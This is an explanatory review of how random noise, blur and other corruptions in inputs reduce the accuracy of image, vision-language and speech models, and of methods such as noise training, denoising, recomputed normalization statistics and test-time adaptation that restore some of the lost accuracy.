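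Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, argue that measuring robustness makes no sense if the model fits the data poorly. That argument conflicts with the choice of an untuned, "average" network. Levene and Harris repeatedly add noise to the test inputs and report a level that the network's error stays below in 95% of the trials. For classifiers, they measure error with the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct labels and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. A network that always gave two classes a 50% chance each would score 0.25 at every noise level, so its poor performance would be clear even though noise didn't affect its score. Their network for the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data scored 0.02 without added noise and had an accuracy of 97.2%.

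The "clean" radar, sonar and accelerometer readings came from real sensors, so they contained some noise even though the researchers added none. The experiment therefore compares lower noise with higher noise. A network trained on truly noise-free readings might rely more on fragile features and lose more accuracy.

### The uncertainty from small test sets

Ibias and colleagues do not state how they divided the data. If they held back a fifth, which is a common choice, the Sonar test set had 42 items. Each item then counts for 2.4 points of accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n items is

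$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 80% on 42 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 42) = 0.062, or about 6 points. A 95% range, roughly two standard errors either way, would run from 68% to 92%. At the same accuracy, the standard error would be about 5 points for Ionosphere and 4 for Breast Cancer, but only 0.3 for Accelerometer and Higgs.

Differences between cells can be more certain than this, because each cell uses the same items, and an item that is difficult in one is likely to be difficult in another. But if adding noise changes whether the network is right on six of the 42 items, in either direction, the standard error of the difference is still about √6/42, or nearly 6 percentage points. Repeating the experiment with new noise averages out the variation between noise draws, but not the variation due to which 42 items are in the test set. Using the same starting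 weights makes the comparison fairer, but other starting weights might give a different ranking.

Other designs work better for small datasets. Mannino and colleagues drew 60 pairs of training and test sets for every combination of training-set size and noise level, and used the same pairs in all four cells, so they could test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Another option is five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn. Each of the 208 Sonar entries is then tested once, which would reduce the standard error at 80% accuracy to about 3 points.

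KEEL's *Attribute Noise data sets*, part of a public data repository, include versions of Ionosphere, Sonar and Wisconsin Breast Cancer with noise in training, testing or both, so a partial replication would be easy. However, KEEL's noise replaces 5% to 20% of each feature's values with random ones, whereas Ibias and colleagues changed every value slightly. A random replacement can be far from the original value, so a cut would remove less of the noise.

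### A related experiment on other tabular data

*The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement of cells without binning. It compares 19 algorithms with errors in the training data, the test data or both. A 2022 version of the paper reports F1 scores for five classifiers, including a small neural network, on customer, credit and survey records. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

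Noise in the test data alone lowered the scores at a fairly steady rate. For the linear classifiers, halving the quality of the features lowered F1 by about 10%. Noise in the training data alone had a less regular effect. Several classifiers' scores barely changed at first and then fell quickly, but on the 1,000 credit records a small amount of noise lowered the neural network's score by more than 10%. With noise in both, the results were similar to those with noisy training data alone, except that the linear classifiers did better.

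On the credit records, noisy training data harmed the neural network more than it harmed the other classifiers, even when the test data was clean. Ibias and colleagues found that binning helped most with this same combination of noisy training data and clean test data. It is uncertain whether binning would have protected this network, because 13 of the 20 features in the credit records are categories, which have no numerical scale to divide into bins.

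## How much accuracy does a clean-trained network lose on noisy inputs?

In 2016, an image network could lose 20 points of accuracy from noise that people hardly notice. In October 2026, ten leading commercial models lost between 0 and 6 points from much stronger noise than some networks failed on in 2016. Newer models are more accurate on clean inputs, and many lose less of that accuracy on noisy ones. Most have probably also seen noisy examples in training, so their results no longer belong in the A(clean, noisy) cell.

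### Severe losses in 2016

Rodner and colleagues tested three networks on photographs of 200 North American bird species. The networks had been trained on ImageNet and then on clean bird photographs. On clean test photographs, AlexNet scored 62.6%, GoogLeNet 77.8% and VGG19 81.3%. Pepper noise that turned 4% of the pixels black lowered accuracy by about 20 points for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and about 10 points for VGG19.

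Rodner and colleagues combined two weaker kinds of noise, which lowered accuracy to 48.5%. One was Gaussian noise in the brightness, with a σ of 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the other was pepper noise in 2% of the pixels. That σ is about 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale, far below the 0.1 that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues count as mild. Rodner and colleagues don't name the network, but the figures fit only AlexNet, so the loss was about 14 points. The pepper noise alone lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and the Gaussian noise alone by about 2. Stronger Gaussian noise, with a σ of 16, lowered AlexNet's accuracy on photographs of flowers from 87.0% to 43.6%.

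Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, raising the noise level σ from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. Average accuracy fell below 20% at a σ of 90, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. The two deepest networks lost accuracy more slowly. Blur was about as harmful as noise, but JPEG compression did little damage until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

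### How the loss grows with the noise level

A network can tolerate weak noise and then fail over a fairly narrow range of stronger noise. A formula from Rodner and colleagues helps explain why. Weak Gaussian noise shifts a network's output by a random amount whose standard deviation is about $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. Here g is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Suppose the output is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, and that this lead is m on the clean image. The probability that noise reverses the lead is then roughly

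$$P(\text{error}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

If m is four times the standard deviation of the shift when σ is 5, the probability of an error is 0.003% at a σ of 5, 2.3% at 10, 16% at 20 and 31% at 40. The approximation treats the network as linear near the clean image, and the researchers found that it became less accurate as the noise grew. It also never gives an error rate above 50%, although a real network's error rate can be well above that under strong noise.

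*AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a small network that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs. Its accuracy was 99.6% on clean photographs and 97.1% at the second of five noise levels, but fell to 67.3% at the third and 20.2% at the fifth. Testing at the second level alone would have missed this steep drop.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The 2016 studies used different noise types and levels, so their results were hard to compare. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted versions of the set.

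| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian; shot (random variation in the amount of light detected); impulse (a colour version of salt-and-pepper) |
| Blur | Defocus; frosted glass; motion; zoom |
| Weather | Snow; frost; fog; brightness |
| Digital | Contrast; elastic (small regions stretched or squeezed); pixelation; JPEG compression |

The rules allow training on other distortions but discourage training on these 15, so the test is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

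Some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet's average error was 92.3% with impulse noise but 56.5% with altered brightness. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's error by AlexNet's. For a corruption c, with $E_{s,c}$ as the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

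For example, AlexNet's average error over the five severity levels of Gaussian noise was 88.6%, while ResNet-50, a deeper and more accurate network, averaged about 70.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error for Gaussian noise is therefore 70.9/88.6, or 80%. Its mean corruption error (mCE), the average of its 15 corruption errors, is 76.7%. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition. Because the mCE averages over all five severity levels, a network that fails only at the highest levels can score the same as one that loses some accuracy at every level.

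A lower mCE also doesn't imply a smaller drop in accuracy. The same figures for Gaussian noise, written as accuracies, are:

| Network | Clean images | Images with Gaussian noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 11.4% | 45.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 29.1% | 47.0 points |

ResNet-50 was more accurate than AlexNet on noisy images only because it was more accurate on all images. Noise raised its error by 47.0 points, slightly more than AlexNet's 45.1. The ratio of these increases, called the relative corruption error, is 104%. ResNet-50's average over all 15 corruptions was 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, but they found smaller drops in some larger networks. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a relative corruption error of 80.1%, although its clean error was only 2.9 points below ResNet-50's.

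Results vary even on a standard test. The ordinary ImageNet network that Yin and colleagues tested had almost the same clean accuracy as this ResNet-50, but it scored 44.9% under five levels of Gaussian noise, compared with 29.1% for the ResNet-50. Differences in training or in how the noisy images were prepared may explain the gap.

### Higher clean accuracy or a smaller drop?

Many recent image models learn general features from huge image collections, and researchers then train a simple classifier on top for a particular task. DINOv2, for instance, learned from 142 million unlabeled images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) lists clean accuracy and mCE for several sizes of DINOv2, enough to estimate the drop in accuracy. AlexNet's error averages 78.9% over the 15 corruptions, so multiplying a model's mCE by 78.9% gives its approximate error on corrupted images.

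| Model | Clean error | mCE | Approximate error on corrupted images | Approximate drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 79% | 35 points |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 61% | 37 points |
| DINOv2, small | 18.8% | 54.3% | 43% | 24 points |
| DINOv2, large | 13.7% | 31.4% | 25% | 11 points |

From ResNet-50 to the large DINOv2, accuracy on corrupted images rose by about 36 points. About 10 of those points came from higher clean accuracy, and the other 26 came from a smaller drop in accuracy between clean and corrupted images. That drop hadn't shrunk at all from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

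Scores have continued to improve. *DINOv3* (2025) gives an mCE of 30.0% for SigLIP 2, a model trained on images paired with text, and reports that the DINOv3 model did better than every other model in the comparison.

Gaussian noise alone now lowers the accuracy of such models only slightly in some tests. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), it reduced accuracy on photographs of food by 5.4 points for CLIP, another model trained on image–text pairs, and by 4.4 points for the largest DINOv2 model. Frosted-glass blur reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4 points.

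### Are these models still clean-trained?

The drop may have shrunk because newer networks handle unfamiliar inputs better, or because their training data already includes noisy images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images, and easily found pictures resembling the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C. A model trained on such a collection has both clean and noisy training data, so its score on noisy images is closer to A(noisy, noisy), with mixed noise types and levels in training, than to A(clean, noisy).

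To test models on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested a large network pretrained on two billion web images, using 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "boat". It scored 99.8% on the ordinary photographs but averaged 57% on the distorted ones, ranging from 88% for a checkerboard of light and dark patches to 25% for stickers. After further training on the six distortions, the average rose to 88%, so about 30 of the 43 points lost were mismatch loss.

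These results show that a large web-trained model can still lose a lot of accuracy when training and test conditions differ. They don't prove that exposure to noise explains the high ImageNet-C scores, since the new distortions may be harder. The 12-point loss that remains after retraining suggests that some are hard even for a network trained on them. Li and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers on most of the new distortions, which suggests that models have also become better at handling unfamiliar distortions.

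Comparisons between existing models can't separate these causes cleanly. *DINOv2* (2023) lists an mCE of 45.3% for OpenCLIP, trained on two billion web images, and 43.9% for iBOT, trained on the curated ImageNet-22k collection. OpenCLIP has the higher error despite its larger dataset, but the models also differ in size and training method. In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*, a network trained on only 1.2 million ImageNet images reaches an mCE of 29.9%, slightly better than the large DINOv2 model. However, it was trained to imitate a DINOv2 model, so it may have inherited features that DINOv2 learned from noisier images.

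### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial models on questions about computer-generated scenes, such as arrangements of shapes and physical objects. They added Gaussian noise with a σ of 15, 25 or 40 to the images and asked the same questions each time. Half of the results are below.

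| Model | No noise | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

Of the ten models, the two with the highest clean accuracy had the smallest and largest losses, so clean accuracy predicted the loss poorly. Small losses among the weaker models are weaker evidence of robustness, because always giving the most common answer would score nearly 40% on the benchmark's main set of questions, and a model near that level has little accuracy to lose. Jawaid and colleagues also warn against treating the small differences between models as precise measures of robustness.

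Some vision-language models lose more accuracy to noise than others. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models with downloadable weights on multiple-choice questions. Strong shot noise lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the Qwen models and 6 for the Molmo models, but by 12 for the InternVL models and 13 for Gemma. Removing the image entirely lowered accuracy by an average of 47 points on MMBench, which tests perception and reasoning, but by only 12 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions on academic subjects.

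A small drop can therefore mean that the model relied little on the image. One small Qwen model scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with clean images and 24.4% without images, and it averaged about half a point higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. Saxena and colleagues account for this by dividing the drop by the accuracy the model gains from seeing the image. For Gemma on MMBench, this gain was 44.1 points, and strong shot noise removed about 29% of it.

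How much a corruption matters also depends on how exact the answer must be. Strong JPEG compression lowered the MMBench scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than 1 point. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash had to transcribe each of 170 diagrams without a mistake. It succeeded on 167 when the diagrams were clean but only 153 at a JPEG quality of 30, a loss of 8.2 percentage points. With even stronger compression, at a quality of 10, it succeeded on 160. Chance may explain that reversal, since a second run on the clean diagrams gave 170. Blurring made almost no difference.

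### Speech recognisers in background noise

Researchers score speech recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) measures two recognisers on read-aloud English with added music and other sounds.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | 100 dB | 25 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
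|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 1.92% | 1.96% | 2.15% | 2.62% | 4.82% | 12.21% |
| Canary | 2.18% | 2.01% | 2.29% | 2.80% | 5.08% | 19.38% |

The speech and the noise have equal energy at 0 decibels, and at −5 decibels the noise has about three times as much. Errors barely rise until the noise is nearly as strong as the speech. Canary did slightly better with a little noise than with almost none. Its developers attribute this to training data that included noisy videos and recordings with live interpreters in the background. Newer systems also do well. NVIDIA's Audex, described in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), had a word error rate of 1.33% on clean recordings and 2.75% on noisy ones.

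Speech research provides more direct evidence that training data matter. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) further trains Whisper, a recogniser originally trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, on Javanese and Sundanese speech. In heavy noise, the largest version had a word error rate of 79.9% after further training on clean recordings, but 41.4% when that training included noise. The model and the languages were the same, so higher general ability can't explain the difference. Whisper's original training on varied audio did not prevent large errors after clean training in a new language.

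Noisy training data only partly explain the low error rates. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) points out that modern recognisers also use context, so they can sometimes supply a word that the noise has hidden. This helps with transcription but makes the recognisers less suitable for judging how clear a recording sounds.

A model that is more accurate on clean inputs can again be less accurate on noisy ones. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares a Gemini model that processes audio directly with a system in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model reads the transcript. Both classified spoken sentences as positive or negative. Gemini was 2.0 points more accurate on clean speech. With several people talking in the background at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, Gemini lost 10.2 points and the Whisper system lost 2.6, which left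 Gemini 5.6 points behind.

### Noise types and levels that still cause large losses

Strong noise that alters each pixel independently still lowers the accuracy of some image models. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy fell visibly starting at severity 3 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise and severity 4 of its shot noise. Only these two of the 19 corruptions (the usual 15 and four extras) consistently lowered accuracy across different image models.

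The type of noise matters as well as its strength. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tests networks on handwritten Tamil characters. ConvNeXt scored 97.82% on clean characters and 97.81% with Gaussian noise at a σ of 30, while other networks with similar clean accuracy did much worse under the same noise. Every network had low accuracy under impulse noise.

Some corruptions that add no random noise lower accuracy more than noise does. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, strong upsampling, a resizing operation, was the most harmful and lowered accuracy on MMBench by 26 to 34 points. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average, and for most models it did more damage than the strongest version. Extra brightness hurt the plant-disease network in *AgroVisNet* more than noise did, lowering its accuracy by an average of 43 points over the five severities.

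In speech, losses become large when the noise is as strong as the voice or when several sounds overlap. *SQuTR* (2026) uses spoken questions to search a collection of documents. Search quality held steady down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels but fell sharply at 0. *RSA-Bench* (2026) adds up to four sources of background noise. In one setting, Qwen3-Omni had a word error rate of 1.7% without added noise, 5.7% with one source and 48% with two. With four sources, the rate was 557%, so the model must have added more than four words for every word spoken. StepAudio2 had a higher rate without added noise, 3.9%, but reached only 67% with four sources.

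## How far can the lost accuracy be restored?

Retraining on the deployment noise removes mismatch loss by definition, and in one recent experiment it raised accuracy on noisy images from about 25% to about 91%. But retraining requires labelled examples, computing time and advance knowledge of the noise, so researchers have also tried repairs that leave most of a clean-trained network unchanged. Depending on the task, these repairs have restored between almost none and more than three quarters of the lost accuracy.

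### Why training on noisy inputs works

Training a network on examples with the deployment noise lowers its loss under that noise. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows how this training changes the network.

Let y(x) be the network's output for input x, let t be the target, and let the loss be the squared error, $(y(x)-t)^2$. Each time an example comes up in training, every input value receives fresh random noise $\xi_i$ with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of the noise in the other values. If the noise is weak, a Taylor expansion gives the output for the noisy input:

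$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}$$

The next step is to put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi_i$ average to zero. The product $\xi_i\xi_j$ averages to σ² when i and j are the same and to zero otherwise. This leaves

$$\text{average loss} \approx (y-t)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + \sigma^2 (y-t)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}$$

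Bishop shows that the last term hardly matters once training has reached the minimum. At that point, the output almost equals the average target for each input, so y − t averages to nearly zero. This leaves the ordinary loss plus σ² times the squared gradient of the output.

Rodner and colleagues used σ times the length of the gradient to estimate how far weak noise shifts an output. The extra term is the square of this product, so noise training adds the output variance caused by noise to the loss.

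For a linear model, $y = w \cdot x$, the gradient is simply the list of weights w. The extra term becomes $\sigma^2\lVert w \rVert^2$, a penalty on squared weights, and the result is exact however strong the noise is. The two-feature example shows the effect. These are the linear rules with the lowest squared error when the targets are +1 and −1, first without added noise and then with added noise of variance 1:

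| Rule | Weights | Loss on clean inputs | Penalty | Loss on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 1.85 and 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.43 | 3.47 |
| Noise-trained | 0.28 and 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The weights have the same ratios as before, 50 to 1 and about 1 to 1, so the accuracies are the same. The clean-trained rule fits clean inputs almost perfectly, but its large weight on the fragile feature gives it a very high loss under noise. Someone with only clean data could find the noise-trained rule by adding the penalty to the loss.

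Bishop also describes a third method, which is to train without noise and then calculate a correction to the finished weights. The calculation requires a second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. For an image network with 11 million weights, that is a table of more than 100 trillion numbers.

### Where the derivation stops applying

Bishop assumes a large training set and a network flexible enough to come close to the best possible output. He derives a penalty for squared error and a similar one for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In the cross-entropy penalty, the squared gradient is divided by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability. The penalty for a given gradient is therefore larger when the network is confident.

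The assumptions about the noise are more restrictive. Salt-and-pepper noise can move a pixel across the whole brightness range, too far for a Taylor expansion to be accurate. It also doesn't have a mean of zero, since a white pixel can only get darker. Blur isn't random, and it changes neighbouring pixels together. The approximation fails even for Gaussian noise if it is strong enough.

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the effect without relying on a Taylor expansion. Training with noise replaces the target function with a smoothed version, its convolution with the noise distribution. Suppose the target jumps from −1 to +1 at an input of 0, the clean inputs are spread evenly, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A noisy reading of 0.5 then comes from a positive clean input 84% of the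 time, so the best output there is 0.68 instead of 1, and the sharp step becomes a slope. Reed and colleagues also note that the network has to go through many more examples to average over the noise.

### How many noisy training images does it take?

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested noise training well outside Bishop's conditions. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on 45,000 photographs, used 5,000 to select the best version, and tested it on the remaining 10,000. Trained without noise, the network scored about 93% on clean photographs.

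The researchers then corrupted 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images. They used Gaussian noise (σ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5), salt-and-pepper noise (5, 10 or 20% of pixels) and Gaussian blur (a width of 0.5, 1 or 2 pixels), one type and strength at a time. They trained ten networks for each setting and averaged the results.

With salt-and-pepper noise in 20% of the pixels, the clean-trained network scored about 25%. When 10 to 20% of the training images had the same noise, accuracy on noisy images rose to about 91%, restoring roughly 66 of the 68 points lost. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the mismatch between training and deployment noise. Training on blurred images raised accuracy under the strongest blur from about 20% to above 80%, restoring at least 60 of the 73 points lost. Under weaker blurs, accuracy reached about 90%. Strong blur probably destroys more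 information because it smears detail across several pixels of a very small picture, while the salt-and-pepper noise leaves four fifths of the pixels untouched.

For Gaussian noise, training with 5% noisy images was enough to raise accuracy substantially. At σ = 0.5, however, accuracy on noisy images stayed below the level reached with weaker noise.

Most of the improvement came from the first 10% of noisy images (4,500 photographs), and adding more made little difference. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues attribute this to regularization, a general improvement in how well a network handles new inputs. But accuracy on clean test images did not rise. A simpler explanation is that the network learned to handle one particular type of noise. It would have needed few examples because a noisy photograph of a frog still has a lot in common with a clean one.

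The loss of accuracy on clean images depended on the corruption used in training. Networks trained with salt-and-pepper noise kept a clean accuracy of about 92% at the mildest strength and 91% at the strongest. With Gaussian noise at a σ of 0.3 or 0.5, clean accuracy fell as the share of noisy training images grew. The two stronger blurs reduced it more, and the paper describes the drop as "around 20%", which could mean a loss of 20 points or a fall to 20%. Much of this loss is probably avoidable, since the researchers report little effect on clean accuracy when only 10% of the training images are corrupted.

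These conditions were favourable because the test images had the same type and strength of corruption as the training images. Outside the laboratory, someone first has to find out what the noise is like. In *Hologram Noise Model for Data Augmentation and Deep Learning*, Terbe, Orzó and colleagues (2024) did this for a microscope used to find worms in samples from waterworks. Its images get noisier as the water or the sample chamber becomes contaminated. There were too few noisy examples to train on, with only 36 for one of the five classes.

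Terbe and colleagues measured the background noise in 70 contaminated images. The noise followed a bell curve, and pixels up to about ten apart tended to be too bright or too dark together. They generated artificial noise with these properties and added it to clean training images half of the time. Accuracy on real noisy images rose from 47% to 71%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 93%. Training with noise that was independent in each pixel lowered accuracy on the noisy images from 47% to 26%. The remaining gap of 22 points could exist because the real noise destroyed information or because the artificial noise was not realistic enough. Nobody trained a network on the real noisy images, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

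### Removing the noise first

With a denoiser, a classifier trained on clean data can be used on noisy inputs without retraining. A filter or a second network estimates the clean version of each input, and the classifier labels that estimate. In *When Image Denoising Meets High-Level Vision Tasks* (2017), denoising raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on noisy photographs from 84.2% to 88.7%, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the top five guesses. A denoiser trained with guidance from the classifier raised it to 89.5%.

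Denoising restores less accuracy when it also removes useful detail. *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise* (2016) found that denoising both the training and test images raised accuracy slightly but did not restore it to the level achieved with the original clean data, probably because the denoisers had smoothed away texture. In 2017, Koziarski and Cyganek compared denoising with noise training, and according to Terbe and colleagues, noise training gave higher accuracy.

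The two can also be combined. The best possible classifier gains nothing from denoising, but real classifiers learn from limited data. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show why this matters. They study two equally common Gaussian classes with d measurements per input. The classifier estimates the average of each class from N training examples and assigns a new input to the nearer average. Its error rate is approximately

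$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{d}{2S}\right) + \frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right)$$

where √S is half the distance between the true class averages, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With √S = 1.5, 2,000 measurements and 500 examples per class, the error rate is 13.8%. If a processing step reduces each input to 1,000 numbers without bringing the class averages closer together, the error rate falls to 10.6%. The step adds no information about the label. It removes noise that would otherwise have made the estimated averages less precise. With unlimited examples, the error rate would be 6.7% either way.

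Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise (σ of 0.25 or 0.4) in both training and test images. Denoising lowered the error rate, and as the number of training images increased, the percentage reduction first grew and then shrank. The peak reduction was larger at σ = 0.25. The denoiser was trained on 15,000 noise-free photographs from outside the classifier's training set, so it added information that the classifier's training images lacked.

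A denoiser can also add wrong detail. In *Restore What Matters*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested face recognition on video filmed from far away through turbulent air, which blurs and warps the picture. A separate restoration network improved one of three recognition measures by 0.9 points but worsened the other two by 0.7 and 0.4. Such networks fill gaps with what is typical of the faces in their training data, which may not match the person in the video.

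Results improved when the researchers trained restoration and recognition together and skipped restoration for videos that were already clear, and all three measures were 0.2 to 1.5 points better than without restoration. In *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026), methods that restore and classify an image together beat a separate denoiser followed by a classifier on every image dataset except the simplest, which served mainly as an illustration.

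### Recomputing normalization statistics

Some of the mismatch comes from a few stored numbers that are easy to replace. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract the mean of each internal feature and divide by its standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values on a consistent scale. After training, the layer normally keeps using the mean and standard deviation of the training data. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but noise changes these to 5 and 2. An average noisy value of 5 then reaches the next layer as (5 − 2)/1 = 3, which would be extreme on clean images.

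Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, correct this without labels and without changing any weights. They run a batch of n noisy images through the network and measure the new mean $\mu_t$ of each feature. They then combine it with the stored mean $\mu_s$:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\mu_t$$

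The variance gets the same treatment. The old statistics count as if they came from N images. If N is 16 and there are eight noisy images, the mean in the example becomes (16 × 2 + 8 × 5)/24 = 3. With plenty of noisy images, N can be 0, so that only the new statistics count.

Recomputing the batch normalization statistics on the corrupted images raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. Its accuracy on clean images is 76.1%, so this recovered just under a third of the lost accuracy. Using eight images at a time was enough to reach 48.6%. Schneider and colleagues take the gain as evidence that the features the network relies on are still present in the corrupted images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found a similar benefit.

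New statistics also help networks trained on noise. A ResNet-50 trained on noise designed to be difficult reached 50.4% accuracy, about the same as the ordinary network with new statistics. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 58.0%.

Recomputing the statistics helps only when the images in a batch have similar corruptions. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruption types and severities together, recomputing barely changed the error rate (61.1% before, 60.9% after). It also didn't help on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary networks nearly always misclassify. Nor did it help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. One network's mean corruption error stayed at about 52%, and a larger network's rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

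The method is still a common baseline in 2026, but it doesn't suit many current models. Vision transformers, the type of network behind CLIP and DINOv2, generally use layer normalization, which computes new statistics for each input and so has no stored means to replace.

### Adjusting weights during use

Test-time adaptation changes some of the weights after deployment, again without labels. A widely used method, TENT, first recomputes the normalization statistics for each batch. It then measures how uncertain the predictions are, using their entropy:

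$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33. TENT takes one training step to lower the average entropy of the batch, changing only the scale and offset that each normalization layer applies to its features. This can help if most of the predictions already lean towards the right class.

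Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 at five severities. The network had trained only on clean images. Its average accuracy was:

| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
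| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

TENT raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, but the new statistics alone account for 12.2 of them. TENT helped most with random noise, raising accuracy by an average of 28 points, compared with 5 for weather effects such as fog. Under the strongest impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 67.0%.

TENT reduced accuracy in 6 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. These were mild changes, such as a slight increase in brightness, where the network was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small (1.1 points for the mildest brightness change), but they matter for a camera whose images are nearly always good.

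A more serious danger comes from the entropy itself. A network that assigns every input to the same class with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, so lowering entropy can lead to a useless network. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, observed this collapse under severe Gaussian noise. They identify three common situations in which adaptation becomes unstable:

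- **Mixed corruptions.** One mean and variance cannot fit several kinds of noise at once.
- **Small batches.** A few images give poor estimates of the statistics.
- **Uneven classes.** If most of the images in a batch show dogs, the statistics describe dogs as much as they describe the noise.

Networks without batch normalization were more stable, but they could still collapse under severe noise. Niu and colleagues reduce the risk by ignoring inputs with very uncertain predictions and by favouring weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. If the average entropy becomes suspiciously low, their method restores the original weights. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches of strong corruptions, but they applied only one corruption at a time.

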